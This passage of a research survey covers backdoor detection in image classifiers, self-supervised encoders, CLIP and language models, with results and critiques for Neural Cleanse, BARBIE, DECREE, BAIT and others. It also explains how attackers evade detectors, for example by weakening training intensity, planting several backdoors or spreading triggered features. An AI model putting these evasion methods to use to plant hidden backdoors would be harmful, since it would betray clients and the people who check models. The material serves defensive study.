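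Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In two of the backdoored models, the detector also flagged clean classes, including 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. The search took 14.6 seconds per class for that model, or 5.2 hours, though stopping early for unpromising classes cut the total to 1.3 hours.

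The search often found a pattern that differed from the attacker's trigger. In the traffic-sign model, it recovered a mask with norm 14.7 in the same corner as the original 4 × 4 square. In a face-recognition model whose trigger had norm 3,481, it found a pattern with norm 311 in a different part of the image. Detection still succeeded because the test needs only a small alteration with the same effect as the trigger.

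Six clean models are too few to estimate the detector's false positive rate, and a threshold of 2 does not determine that rate. Wang, Yao and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, but the detector takes the smallest of many norms. If the norms of ten clean classes were independent draws from a normal distribution, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean about 21% of the time. A client would have to set the threshold using models it knew to be clean.

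### Triggers that do not stand out

The simplest way to raise the norm is to enlarge the trigger. On the traffic-sign task, Neural Cleanse began to miss backdoors when the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for one of the face-recognition tasks. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because it takes a larger change to the image to cause misclassification across more classes.

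Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found a much lower limit on trigger size for CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor with a trigger of up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with a 6% trigger, and none with a larger one. They also point out that an attacker has little need for a small trigger, because nobody sees it until the attack. In another CIFAR-10 comparison with 6% triggers, more clean data improved detection, from 20% when the search used one image per class to about 67% when it used all 50,000 training images.

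The provider can also plant several backdoors at once. Suppose five of the ten classes have norms of 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32, and the others have norms of 100, 101, 104, 106 and 110. The median drops to 66, the MAD rises to 38, and the index for 24 is only about 0.7. The outlier test misses all five backdoored classes, though a person reading the list would notice the two groups. In an all-to-all attack, every class is easy to reach, so the two groups can disappear. Wang, Yao and colleagues could detect up to 3 backdoored classes out of 10 on the digit task and 8 out of 43 on the traffic-sign task.

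A source-specific backdoor responds to the trigger only in images from certain classes. If a sticker changes the classification of stop signs but not of other signs, no small alteration moves all the other classes into the target class. The client can search each pair of source and target classes separately, which caught such a backdoor on the digit task. With ten classes, this takes 90 searches instead of 10.

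Some triggers don't fit the mask-and-pattern formula. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), argues that existing trigger inversion methods assumed a fixed pattern in the pixels and so missed triggers such as a change of image style. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports a different problem with WaNet, an attack that warps the image. The recovered triggers were small for both clean and backdoored class pairs, so the backdoored pairs did not stand out. The same test easily caught the other attacks in the study, except for an all-to-all version of BadNets.

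The search for a trigger can also go wrong. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 model as the trigger for "airplane" and ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. In 60% of cases it found a pattern like the rectangle, and in the other 40% it found one that looked like a wing. Adding wings to a picture of a frog also makes the model answer "airplane", but it takes a larger alteration than the rectangle does. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows the reverse problem, in which the search recovers a trigger that works almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. Such a pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on most inputs and can exist without any backdoor.

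### Other quantities to measure

ABS sets the activation of one neuron inside the network to a range of values and records how the output changes. If the neuron strongly raises the score of one class whatever the input, ABS flags it as suspicious and searches for a trigger that activates it. The search is necessary because a neuron that responds to wings may also raise the score for "airplane". Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. Using only one image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings.

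ABS explicitly assumes that the trigger works on images from any class and that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score. An attacker who spreads the backdoor over several interacting neurons breaks the second assumption, and testing groups of neurons would greatly enlarge the search.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid specifying what a trigger looks like. For each class $c$, they search the whole space of possible images for the largest margin by which the model can prefer that class to every other:

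$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $g_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability. The search starts from random noise and needs no clean images. A trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image, so training can teach the model to give it an exceptionally high score, whereas real airplanes vary and the model has to recognise them from many weak cues.

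We can see why in a linear model, assuming that training separates every example by a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean frog $x$ must score at least $\tau$ higher as a frog than as an airplane, and the same frog with an added trigger $v$ must score at least $\tau$ higher as an airplane. Because the model is linear, subtracting the clean frog's scores from the triggered frog's scores leaves only the effect of the trigger. That effect must favor "airplane" over "frog" by at least $2\tau$, since the trigger has to cancel the clean frog's lead of at least $\tau$ and then give "airplane" a lead of at least $\tau$.

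MM-BD fits a distribution to the margins of all classes except the one with the largest, $r_{\max}$, and computes

$$pv=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the probability that a margin drawn from this distribution is no larger than $r_{\max}$. It flags the model if the result is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest margin must lie above about the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution. The exponent makes the test stricter as the number of classes grows, a correction that the fixed threshold in Neural Cleanse lacks.

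In comparisons by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did well on patches but failed on a trigger that slightly changes a single pixel. PT-RED, a detector designed for small additive changes, had the opposite weakness. MM-BD handled both, but it assumes that the trigger has something in common across images, that the attack succeeds often, and that the client's classes are reasonably balanced, since a class with many more examples can also acquire an unusually large margin. An attacker who controls training can penalise the margin directly, though Wang, Xiang and colleagues found this slow because every training step then includes a search for the largest margin.

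TED examines individual inputs rather than whole models. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it after showing that a backdoor can defeat distance-based detectors if its triggers vary from image to image and work only on chosen source classes. TED uses ranks instead of distances. At each layer of the network, it sorts a set of clean images by their closeness to the input and finds the rank of the nearest one from the class that the model predicts. If the input is a real airplane, another airplane should rank near the top at most layers. If it is a frog with a trigger that makes the model predict "airplane", the closest images might be frogs at first, with the nearest airplane in 80th place and reaching first place only in the later layers.

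TED can detect a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives, usually after deployment. It also needs enough clean images for the ranks to be meaningful. *TED++* (2025) addresses this weakness by comparing each input with the region that clean examples occupy at each layer. Attackers have also developed attacks that deliberately distort the neighbour relations TED relies on, and *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens TED against them.

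A meta-classifier is a model that classifies other models. The client trains many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell them apart, for example by their weight statistics or their outputs on chosen inputs. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) feed a network specially prepared patterns and check the output for signs of a backdoor. The method relies on the provider's backdoor resembling those in the shadow models. It is also poorly suited to outsourcing, since a client that lacks the resources to train one model would have to train hundreds, although these can be smaller.

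### Changing how strongly the model learns the backdoor

An attacker can evade many of these tests without inventing a new trigger. Jia and colleagues used BadNets, an attack that Neural Cleanse was designed to catch, but lowered the learning rate on the poisoned examples. This weakens the link between the trigger and its target class, so the target's anomaly index falls towards those of the other classes. When the learning rate was a hundredth of that for clean examples, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The researchers trained ten models at each setting, so the exact share is uncertain.

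A weaker backdoor may also be less useful to the attacker. Jia and colleagues count any attack success rate above chance, so the trigger may not work reliably in the missed models. A provider that only poisons data can instead weaken the backdoor by poisoning fewer examples.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, made a fairer test by requiring every attack to work. They fine-tuned language models to classify text, with a rare word, a sentence or a sentence structure as the trigger, and varied what they call training intensity, or how strongly a model fits the poisoned data:

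| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reaches 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

All the resulting backdoors succeeded at least 70% of the time, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Yan and colleagues then tried two trigger-inversion detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier that had won a detection competition. The meta-classifier summarises each layer's weights by their minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation. On a standard benchmark, the three detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of backdoored models.

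The largest change came on HSOL, a hate-speech dataset. With RoBERTa-Large and a sentence as the trigger, the meta-classifier caught 100% of the moderately trained backdoors, 89% of the conservative ones and none of the aggressive ones. With the smaller RoBERTa-Base, departing from moderate training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On Llama 3.2 1B, a generative model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the meta-classifier caught 77% of the moderate backdoors, 17% of the conservative ones and 7% of the aggressive ones.

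The three detectors failed for different reasons. Aggressive training moves the weights far from their starting values, so their statistics no longer resemble those of the shadow models. It also makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar ones, so a gradient descent search for the trigger has no slope to follow. After conservative training the slope remains, but the loss at the true trigger is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reaches the trigger may still reject it as a poor candidate.

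DBS, however, caught most of the single-word backdoors on HSOL at every intensity, because one rare word is comparatively easy to find. Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the meta-classifier's training set, and detectors could search more widely or adjust their thresholds. These changes would probably catch the attacks in the study, but a provider can choose from a continuous range of settings and test its model against any published detector before delivery. High scores on a benchmark built with default settings are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a backdoor from a provider trying to evade it.

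### BARBIE and the need for clean models

The attacks on latent separability defeated methods that measure the distance between clean and triggered features. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, keep the idea that a backdoor changes a model's internal features but measure how strongly the features of each class control the output. They cut the network near the middle, take typical features $v_b$ and $v_k$ for two classes, and mix them. The relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the answer from $b$ to $k$:

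$$\mathrm{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta:\ f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k\big)=k\}$$

where $f_c$ is the second part of the network. A score of 0.65 means that class $b$ keeps control until the mixture contains 65% of class $k$. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the target class of an ordinary patch backdoor had an average score of 0.65, and that of an Adaptive-Patch backdoor had 0.35. The averages reported for a clean model were 0.52 and 0.44. A backdoor that hides among clean features thus shows up as an unusually low score instead of an unusually high one.

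BARBIE needs no images because it finds typical features for each class by optimization. It also finds a second set of features that favors one class while suppressing the others, which makes features caused by a trigger more prominent. It then calculates the scores for every pair of classes, along with averages and other statistics, and flags a model whose values fall outside the range for known clean models. The table gives the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models that three of the detectors caught.

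| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, any source class | 8.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Patch, one source class | 16.7% | 8.4% | 92.8% |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 10.2% | 6.1% | 84.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 16.0% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Different trigger for each image, one target | 0% | 6.5% | 100% |
| Different trigger for each image, many targets | 10.6% | 4.2% | 100% |

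False positive rates were between 4.4% and 6.4% for Neural Cleanse, between 3.5% and 4.2% for ABS, and 3.65% for BARBIE. The sharp drop in ABS's detection when the patch works on only one source class is expected from its stated assumption. The result for Neural Cleanse on ordinary patches is harder to explain, since Wang, Xiang and colleagues found it effective against patches on the same dataset. The two groups used different network architectures and set the thresholds differently, so the 8.2% result is better evidence of Neural Cleanse's sensitivity to such choices than of its typical performance.

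The comparison also includes MNTD, a meta-classifier trained on 1,024 shadow models for each task. Its reported true and false positive rates add up to nearly 100% in almost every row. This would happen if the reported false positive rate were actually the share of backdoors missed rather than the share of clean models flagged, so the MNTD results are a poor basis for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BARBIE against two attacks designed to evade it. One trained the model to give triggered inputs features like those of clean images from the target class, and the other spread the triggered features apart to make them harder for BARBIE to reconstruct. BARBIE caught nearly all of these models. Both attacks add a term to the training objective, whereas the attacks that defeated the detectors in Yan and colleagues' tests changed the training intensity. With models built on self-supervised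 encoders, BARBIE caught at least 97.8% of the BadEncoder backdoors and 74% to 86% of those planted by DRUPE, a later attack that makes the distribution of triggered features resemble that of clean features. The false positive rate was about 6% in both cases.

An outsourcing client may have difficulty obtaining enough clean models. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 60 clean models of the same architecture, trained on the same dataset, to set the normal range for each task. When they used fewer, the false positive rate rose sharply. The method still caught at least 77% of the backdoors in every test when 5% of the reference models were backdoored. Zhang and colleagues expect the operators of model-sharing platforms to have collections of clean models or to obtain them from trusted third parties.

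A client that has ordered one custom model has no such collection. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore exclude clean reference models from their setting, noting that a client with a clean classifier for the same task could use it instead of the suspect one. A client that cannot train reference models would have to buy them from other providers, which might also have planted backdoors.

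## Detection when training data have few labels or none

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD look for a class that stands out from the others. An encoder has no classes, so Neural Cleanse has no trigger sizes to compare and MM-BD has no class scores to calculate a margin from. The attacker's target becomes a class only when someone builds a classifier on the encoder. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which introduced the frequency trigger for contrastive learning, reports that defences against supervised backdoors are not easy to adapt to this setting.

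The client could build a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier for backdoors. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The encoder's backdoor gave triggered images the features of a particular picture of the digit "one" from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The researchers built three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

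| Classifier trained on | Includes the attacker's target class | Neural Cleanse index (flagged above 2) | ABS score (flagged above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles (STL-10) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both detectors flagged only the house-number classifier. A client that plans several uses for an encoder would have to build and scan a classifier for each, and could still miss a target class that none of them contains. CLIP can also classify images without a trained classifier, by choosing the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose features are closest to the image's. The user can change the list of captions at any time, so there is no fixed classifier to scan.

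Meta-classifiers do not need classes, but they need many example models. Feng and colleagues estimate that MNTD would require 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders. One attack took 48 hours to produce a backdoored encoder. At that rate, training the 2,048 backdoored encoders one after another would take more than 11 years.

### Semi-supervised training

The model may label all the poisoned images correctly, in which case comparing each image with its label won't reveal them. A client can still run Neural Cleanse, because a semi-supervised model is an ordinary classifier once training ends. However, Neural Cleanse may not do much better, because it tends to miss large triggers such as the repeating one used by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

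Few defences specifically address training with few or no labels. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) presents one, Backdoor Invalidator, which combines Gaussian blurring with two changes to how the model learns, all meant to weaken the association between the trigger and the target class. It cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8% without reducing accuracy on clean data. Because it works during training, it could protect a client that collected poisoned images from the internet and sent them to an honest provider, but not a client whose provider is the attacker.

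### Searching unlabelled data for poison

Pan and colleagues ran the first broad test of poisoned-data detectors across different types of training, but left out semi-supervised training. They compared their own detector, ASSET, with seven existing ones in 56 attack settings. The settings covered supervised training from scratch, self-supervised training and transfer learning, in which someone trains an existing model further on labelled data.

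The existing detectors were inconsistent even with supervised training. The best detector, confusion training, found an average of 83.5% of poisoned images across seven attacks. None of the seven detectors found more than 12% of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack that altered only 0.05% of the data.

For the self-supervised tests, Pan and colleagues excluded confusion training and another detector, STRIP, because both need labels. They adapted the other five. Activation clustering, for example, normally examines one class at a time, but without labels it had to examine the whole dataset at once. The five adapted detectors found, on average, between 0.6% and 25.7% of the poisoned images.

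The spectral-signature formula helps to explain why class labels matter. The frequency trigger was on 10% of the target class's images but only 1% of the dataset. Within the class, a gap of size $\Delta$ between clean and poisoned features adds $0.09\Delta^2$ to the variance. Across the whole dataset, the same gap adds about $0.01\Delta^2$. Features across the dataset also differ between kinds of object, such as airplanes and frogs, so the direction of greatest variance is likely to separate those kinds rather than clean images from poisoned ones. The spectral method found 1.2% of these poisoned images.

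The low averages overstate the failure because two of the three self-supervised attacks barely worked. When a model has hardly learned the trigger, the poison is harder to detect from the model's features, and missing it does less harm. The third attack, which used a frequency trigger, worked 81.4% of the time. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual correlations among features, found 73.4% of that attack's poisoned images. Removing the images it flagged lowered the attack success rate to 16.8%.

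Transfer learning keeps the labels, but it still caused problems for detection methods that rely on features. The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each detector found. The first two columns use the same attack and poisoning rate. In the transfer case, only the last layer of an existing model was trained further.

| Detector | Supervised, Blended trigger, 20% poison | Transfer, Blended trigger, 20% poison | Self-supervised, frequency trigger, 1% poison |
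|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 97.7% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| SPECTRE (a more robust spectral method) | 99.7% | 68.5% | 0.4% |
| Beatrix | 99.7% | 13.1% | 73.4% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 0.6% | 36.8% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.4% |

When training changes only the last layer, the features come from a model trained without the trigger. That model has no special features for triggered images, so the backdoor consists entirely of how the last layer uses ordinary features. A triggered image of a frog can therefore still have features much like those of other frog images. Pan and colleagues also found more overlap between clean and poisoned features in transfer learning generally, because the model starts with what it learned in earlier training.

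ASSET avoids relying on features that a model happens to have learned. It trains a separate detector model to respond differently to clean and poisoned images. Besides the suspect training set $D_t$, it uses a small set $D_b$ of images known to be clean, which need no labels. The basic objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\big[V(f_\theta(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\big[V(f_\theta(x))\big]$$

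where $V$ is the variance of the model's outputs for a single image. It is low when all the outputs are about equal and high when some are much larger than others.

Training alternates between lowering $V$ on a batch of known clean images and raising it on a batch from the suspect set. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the known clean ones, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images end up with a high $V$ because no matching decrease offsets the increase.

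If only a few images in the suspect set are poisoned, the upward step acts almost entirely on clean images. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that selects likely poison from each batch, and applies the upward step only to those images. The loop trains a small network to distinguish suspect images from known clean ones, using features from a model trained on the suspect data. The network cannot reliably separate clean images in the two sets, which are of the same kinds, so the images it most confidently identifies as suspect are likely to be poisoned. When 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were poisoned, ASSET found all 25 for the BadNets attack and 21 for the Blended attack.

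ASSET chooses a cutoff by fitting a normal distribution to the lower half of the scores, then flags any image whose score would be extremely unlikely under that distribution. This assumes that at most half of the data are poisoned.

Pan and colleagues report that ASSET beat the best existing methods by an average of 69.3 percentage points in self-supervised learning and 33.2 in transfer learning. The self-supervised gain matches their detailed results, in which ASSET averaged 95.0% and Beatrix 25.7%. In transfer learning, however, ASSET averaged 97.2% and the best existing method, SPECTRE, averaged 70.4%, so the gain was 26.8 points, not 33.2. ASSET's lead over confusion training, which averaged 63.8%, was about 33 points.

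An attacker who knew the detector model and the clean images could add noise to the poisoned images to hide them. For the BadNets attack, this reduced the share of poisoned images that ASSET found from 99.5% to 60.6%, and the backdoor still worked 58.3% of the time after the defender removed the flagged images. The noise was much less effective when the defender used a different model architecture.

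A client could use ASSET to check data gathered from outsiders before sending them to a provider, but not to check data that only the provider holds.

### DECREE and the clustering of triggered features

An outsourcing client needs a test that works on the encoder alone. Feng and colleagues developed one, DECREE, after comparing the features of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a clean encoder, adding a trigger raised the average similarity between images only from 0.22 to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99 because the backdoor gave all the triggered images almost the same features.

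DECREE therefore looks for the smallest change that makes different images look alike to the encoder. Using the same mask $m$ and pattern $p$ as Neural Cleanse, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(E(x'_i),E(x'_j)\big)>0.99$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $x'_i$ is image $i$ with the candidate trigger and $N$ is the number of images in a batch. The search needs no target, because any region where the features gather will do.

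DECREE produces only one trigger per encoder, so it cannot compare trigger sizes within a model as Neural Cleanse does. Feng and colleagues instead flag an encoder if the trigger's norm is less than 10% of the largest possible norm. For a 32 × 32 image, this means a norm below about 102. The 2026 attack study *Poison-then-Hide* uses the same threshold when it tests encoders with DECREE.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and two of the clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.8%. Each encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also worked with images from a different dataset, so a client can use it without the provider's data. In the three encoders it missed, the attacker's target was a text description. Several captions can express the same target, so the features of triggered inputs are less similar to each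 other. A slightly higher threshold would have caught these encoders too, but a client would not know which kind of attack to expect when setting it.

These results apply to strong backdoors with small, fixed triggers. When the attacker's target was an image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. They also tried an attack that made the features of triggered images less similar. DECREE recovered a trigger covering 14% of the image and wrongly judged the encoder clean. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that an attacker must sacrifice success to evade detection, but a backdoor that works that often is still dangerous.

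DECREE can also fail on triggers that cover the whole image, including the frequency trigger. This gap is serious for outsourced training because a provider can plant a backdoor with the frequency trigger by altering only the data.

### Backdoors without a tight cluster

Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), showed that a backdoor can succeed almost as often without the clustering that DECREE looks for. Their attack, DRUPE, moves the features of triggered images into the range of clean features and spreads them out. The average similarity between triggered images was 0.39, compared with 0.96 for BadEncoder and 0.31 for clean images. DRUPE succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for BadEncoder.

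DECREE flagged none of the ten encoders backdoored with DRUPE, but it flagged all ten for each of four other attacks. On a CIFAR-10 encoder, Beatrix distinguished triggered images from an equal number of clean ones with 97% accuracy for BadEncoder and 52% for DRUPE, compared with 50% for random guessing.

DRUPE's triggered images gather around several points instead of one. To recover a small trigger, DECREE would need a batch of images that all move to the same point. If there are three points and the search uses 15 images, the chance of picking such a batch at random is about

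$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{14}\approx 2\times10^{-7}$$

or one in five million. Tao and colleagues also tested defenders who knew how the attack worked. Grouping clean images by their features before running DECREE gave only 60% accuracy, even when the defender knew the number of points. DECREE became reliable only when at least 80% of the images belonged to the same group, which a defender has no evident way to arrange.

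DRUPE requires control of the training process, so a provider that only poisons data cannot use it. Such a provider could instead use the data-poisoning attack described in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), which both supervised and self-supervised detectors struggle to find. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) also explains that detection without class information is possible because triggered features are concentrated, and presents an attack designed not to be easily detected this way.

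A client that builds a classifier still has some protection, because it can test the classifier with BARBIE if it has enough clean reference models. In one test, training the whole model further, instead of just a small classifier on top, cut DRUPE's success rate from 96.7% to 48.6%. Tao and colleagues note that few users have the resources to do this with a large encoder, which is often why they obtained it from someone else.

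### Models that match images with text

In a model such as CLIP, the attacker's target can be a word or phrase. The client can search for it, but the number of possibilities makes this difficult. *SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Neural Cleanse would take 20 days to try all 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary.

SEER searches for the image trigger and the target text together, by minimising

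$$(1-S)+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert F-F_0\rVert_2$$

Here $F$ is a list of text features the search can adjust, and $S$ is the average cosine similarity between $F$ and the features of images with the candidate trigger. The search starts from $F_0$, the average features of the whole vocabulary. The second term keeps the trigger small, and the third keeps $F$ from moving too far from ordinary text. After each step, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to $F$. In one backdoored model whose target was "airplane", the word "airplanes" rose from rank 34,662 to first after one iteration. In the clean version, the top words were less closely related and kept changing.

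SEER flags a model if $-\log(1-S)$ exceeds 3, which means the similarity $S$ is above about 0.95. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 backdoored models and 50 clean ones. SEER detected 46 of the backdoored models, including 8 of 10 with BadEncoder, and flagged none of the clean ones. A search took less than ten minutes. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing that backdoored models usually scored above 3 and clean ones below it, so SEER may perform worse on new models. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, finding no false positives among 50 clean models would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

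The trigger can also be in the text. DECREE does not handle text triggers because it searches by making small continuous changes to pixels, and words cannot be changed that way. AMDET, the detector in *Assimilation Matters* (2025), examines the text encoders of CLIP and two similar models, LongCLIP and SigLIP. It recovers features that act like a trigger, which takes about 4 to 6.5 minutes on average, depending on the model and attack. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that are correct, were between 88% and 93%.

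Another approach checks images after deployment. According to *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, the features of an ordinary image are close to its caption and to paraphrases of that caption, while those of a triggered image are close to the target caption but not to its paraphrases. If an image matches "a photo of an airplane" much better than "a picture showing a plane", it may contain a trigger. An attacker might weaken this signal by varying the wording of the captions in the poisoned data.

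A provider can also plant a backdoor without changing either of CLIP's encoders. Clients often adapt CLIP to a task through prompt tuning methods such as CoCoOp, which keep the image and text encoders fixed and train a small added network to adjust the text prompt for each image. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, consider a client that outsources this tuning. They call the provider semi-honest because it appears to follow the tuning protocol, but they give it complete control over tuning, which makes it a training-level adversary. The backdoor is in the small network, so testing the encoders cannot find it.

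Prompt tuning also restores the list of classes. For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for one faint change $\delta$ to the whole image that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and class $c$, and no pixel value can change by more than 4/255 of its range. This is a margin like MM-BD's, but the same faint change has to work on many images. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task. CLIP-Inspector then scores each class by how often the change works and how easily the search finds it, and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average for all the classes.

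Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on ten clean models and 40 backdoored ones, with four types of attack. One of the attacks, BadCLIP, is different from the attack of the same name on CLIP's image encoder. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two backdoors and flagging one clean model. Flagging every model would have got 40 right, so a more informative measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This was 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector and 0.495, no better than chance, for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, while some of these triggers change the whole image very slightly.

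Jindal and colleagues also tested a provider that trained the model to ignore close approximations of its trigger. This training reduced the attack's success rate by 30% to 40% on average, and CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. All three errors in the main test involved datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart, such as aircraft models and textures.

One error in ten clean models is too little evidence to estimate the false positive rate, and the threshold does not determine the rate either, as with Neural Cleanse. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed scores would be at least two standard deviations above the mean about 68% of the time, though the scores of real clean models evidently behave differently. The tests also used lists of at most 50 candidate classes that always included the attacker's target. A client with 1,000 classes would have to check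 them all, which would take up to 20 hours on one high-end processor at the reported speed of just under an hour per 50 classes.

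## Detection in autoregressive models

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class and compares the results. A language model has no list of classes, and the attacker can choose any sequence of tokens as the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target praising a political candidate. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length, too many for a client to run a separate trigger search for each.

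Finding the trigger is hard even if the client knows the target. A 100,000-token vocabulary allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible 3-token triggers, and testing a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years. Detectors for image models search by following the gradient, but this does not work directly on tokens. A small step that lowers the loss usually ends at a point that matches no token, and the nearest token may raise the loss.

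Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together. They trained a LLaMA-2 model to produce a sentence endorsing animal cruelty when the prompt contained "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four search methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. One of these methods, DBS, had detected most single-word backdoors in text classifiers.

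A search can also find words that produce the suspected response because of their ordinary meaning. Adding "magnificent" to a film review makes a positive judgement more likely in any model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the suspected response.

### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT detects backdoors without searching for the trigger, by using a side effect of next-token training. A model that learns to produce the target after the trigger also learns to predict each target token from the ones before it.

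Suppose 1% of the training replies are "Click <malicious_url> for more information", and one clean reply in 10,000 also begins with "Click". Among all replies that begin with "Click", the poisoned share is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.0001}\approx 99\%$$

Once its reply begins with "Click", the model will therefore tend to continue with the malicious link, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

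Shen and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over arbitrary prompts, that the model produces the $t$-th token of the target after the earlier ones. Under their assumptions,

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability that the model gives to the whole correct response is $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The proof assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned data and that the model is about equally confident at each step.

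BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities and extends the sequence with the most likely token, up to a length of 20 tokens. For most starting tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averaged probabilities spread over many tokens. BAIT abandons a sequence when the entropy, a measure of this spread, reaches 1. The score of a completed sequence is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

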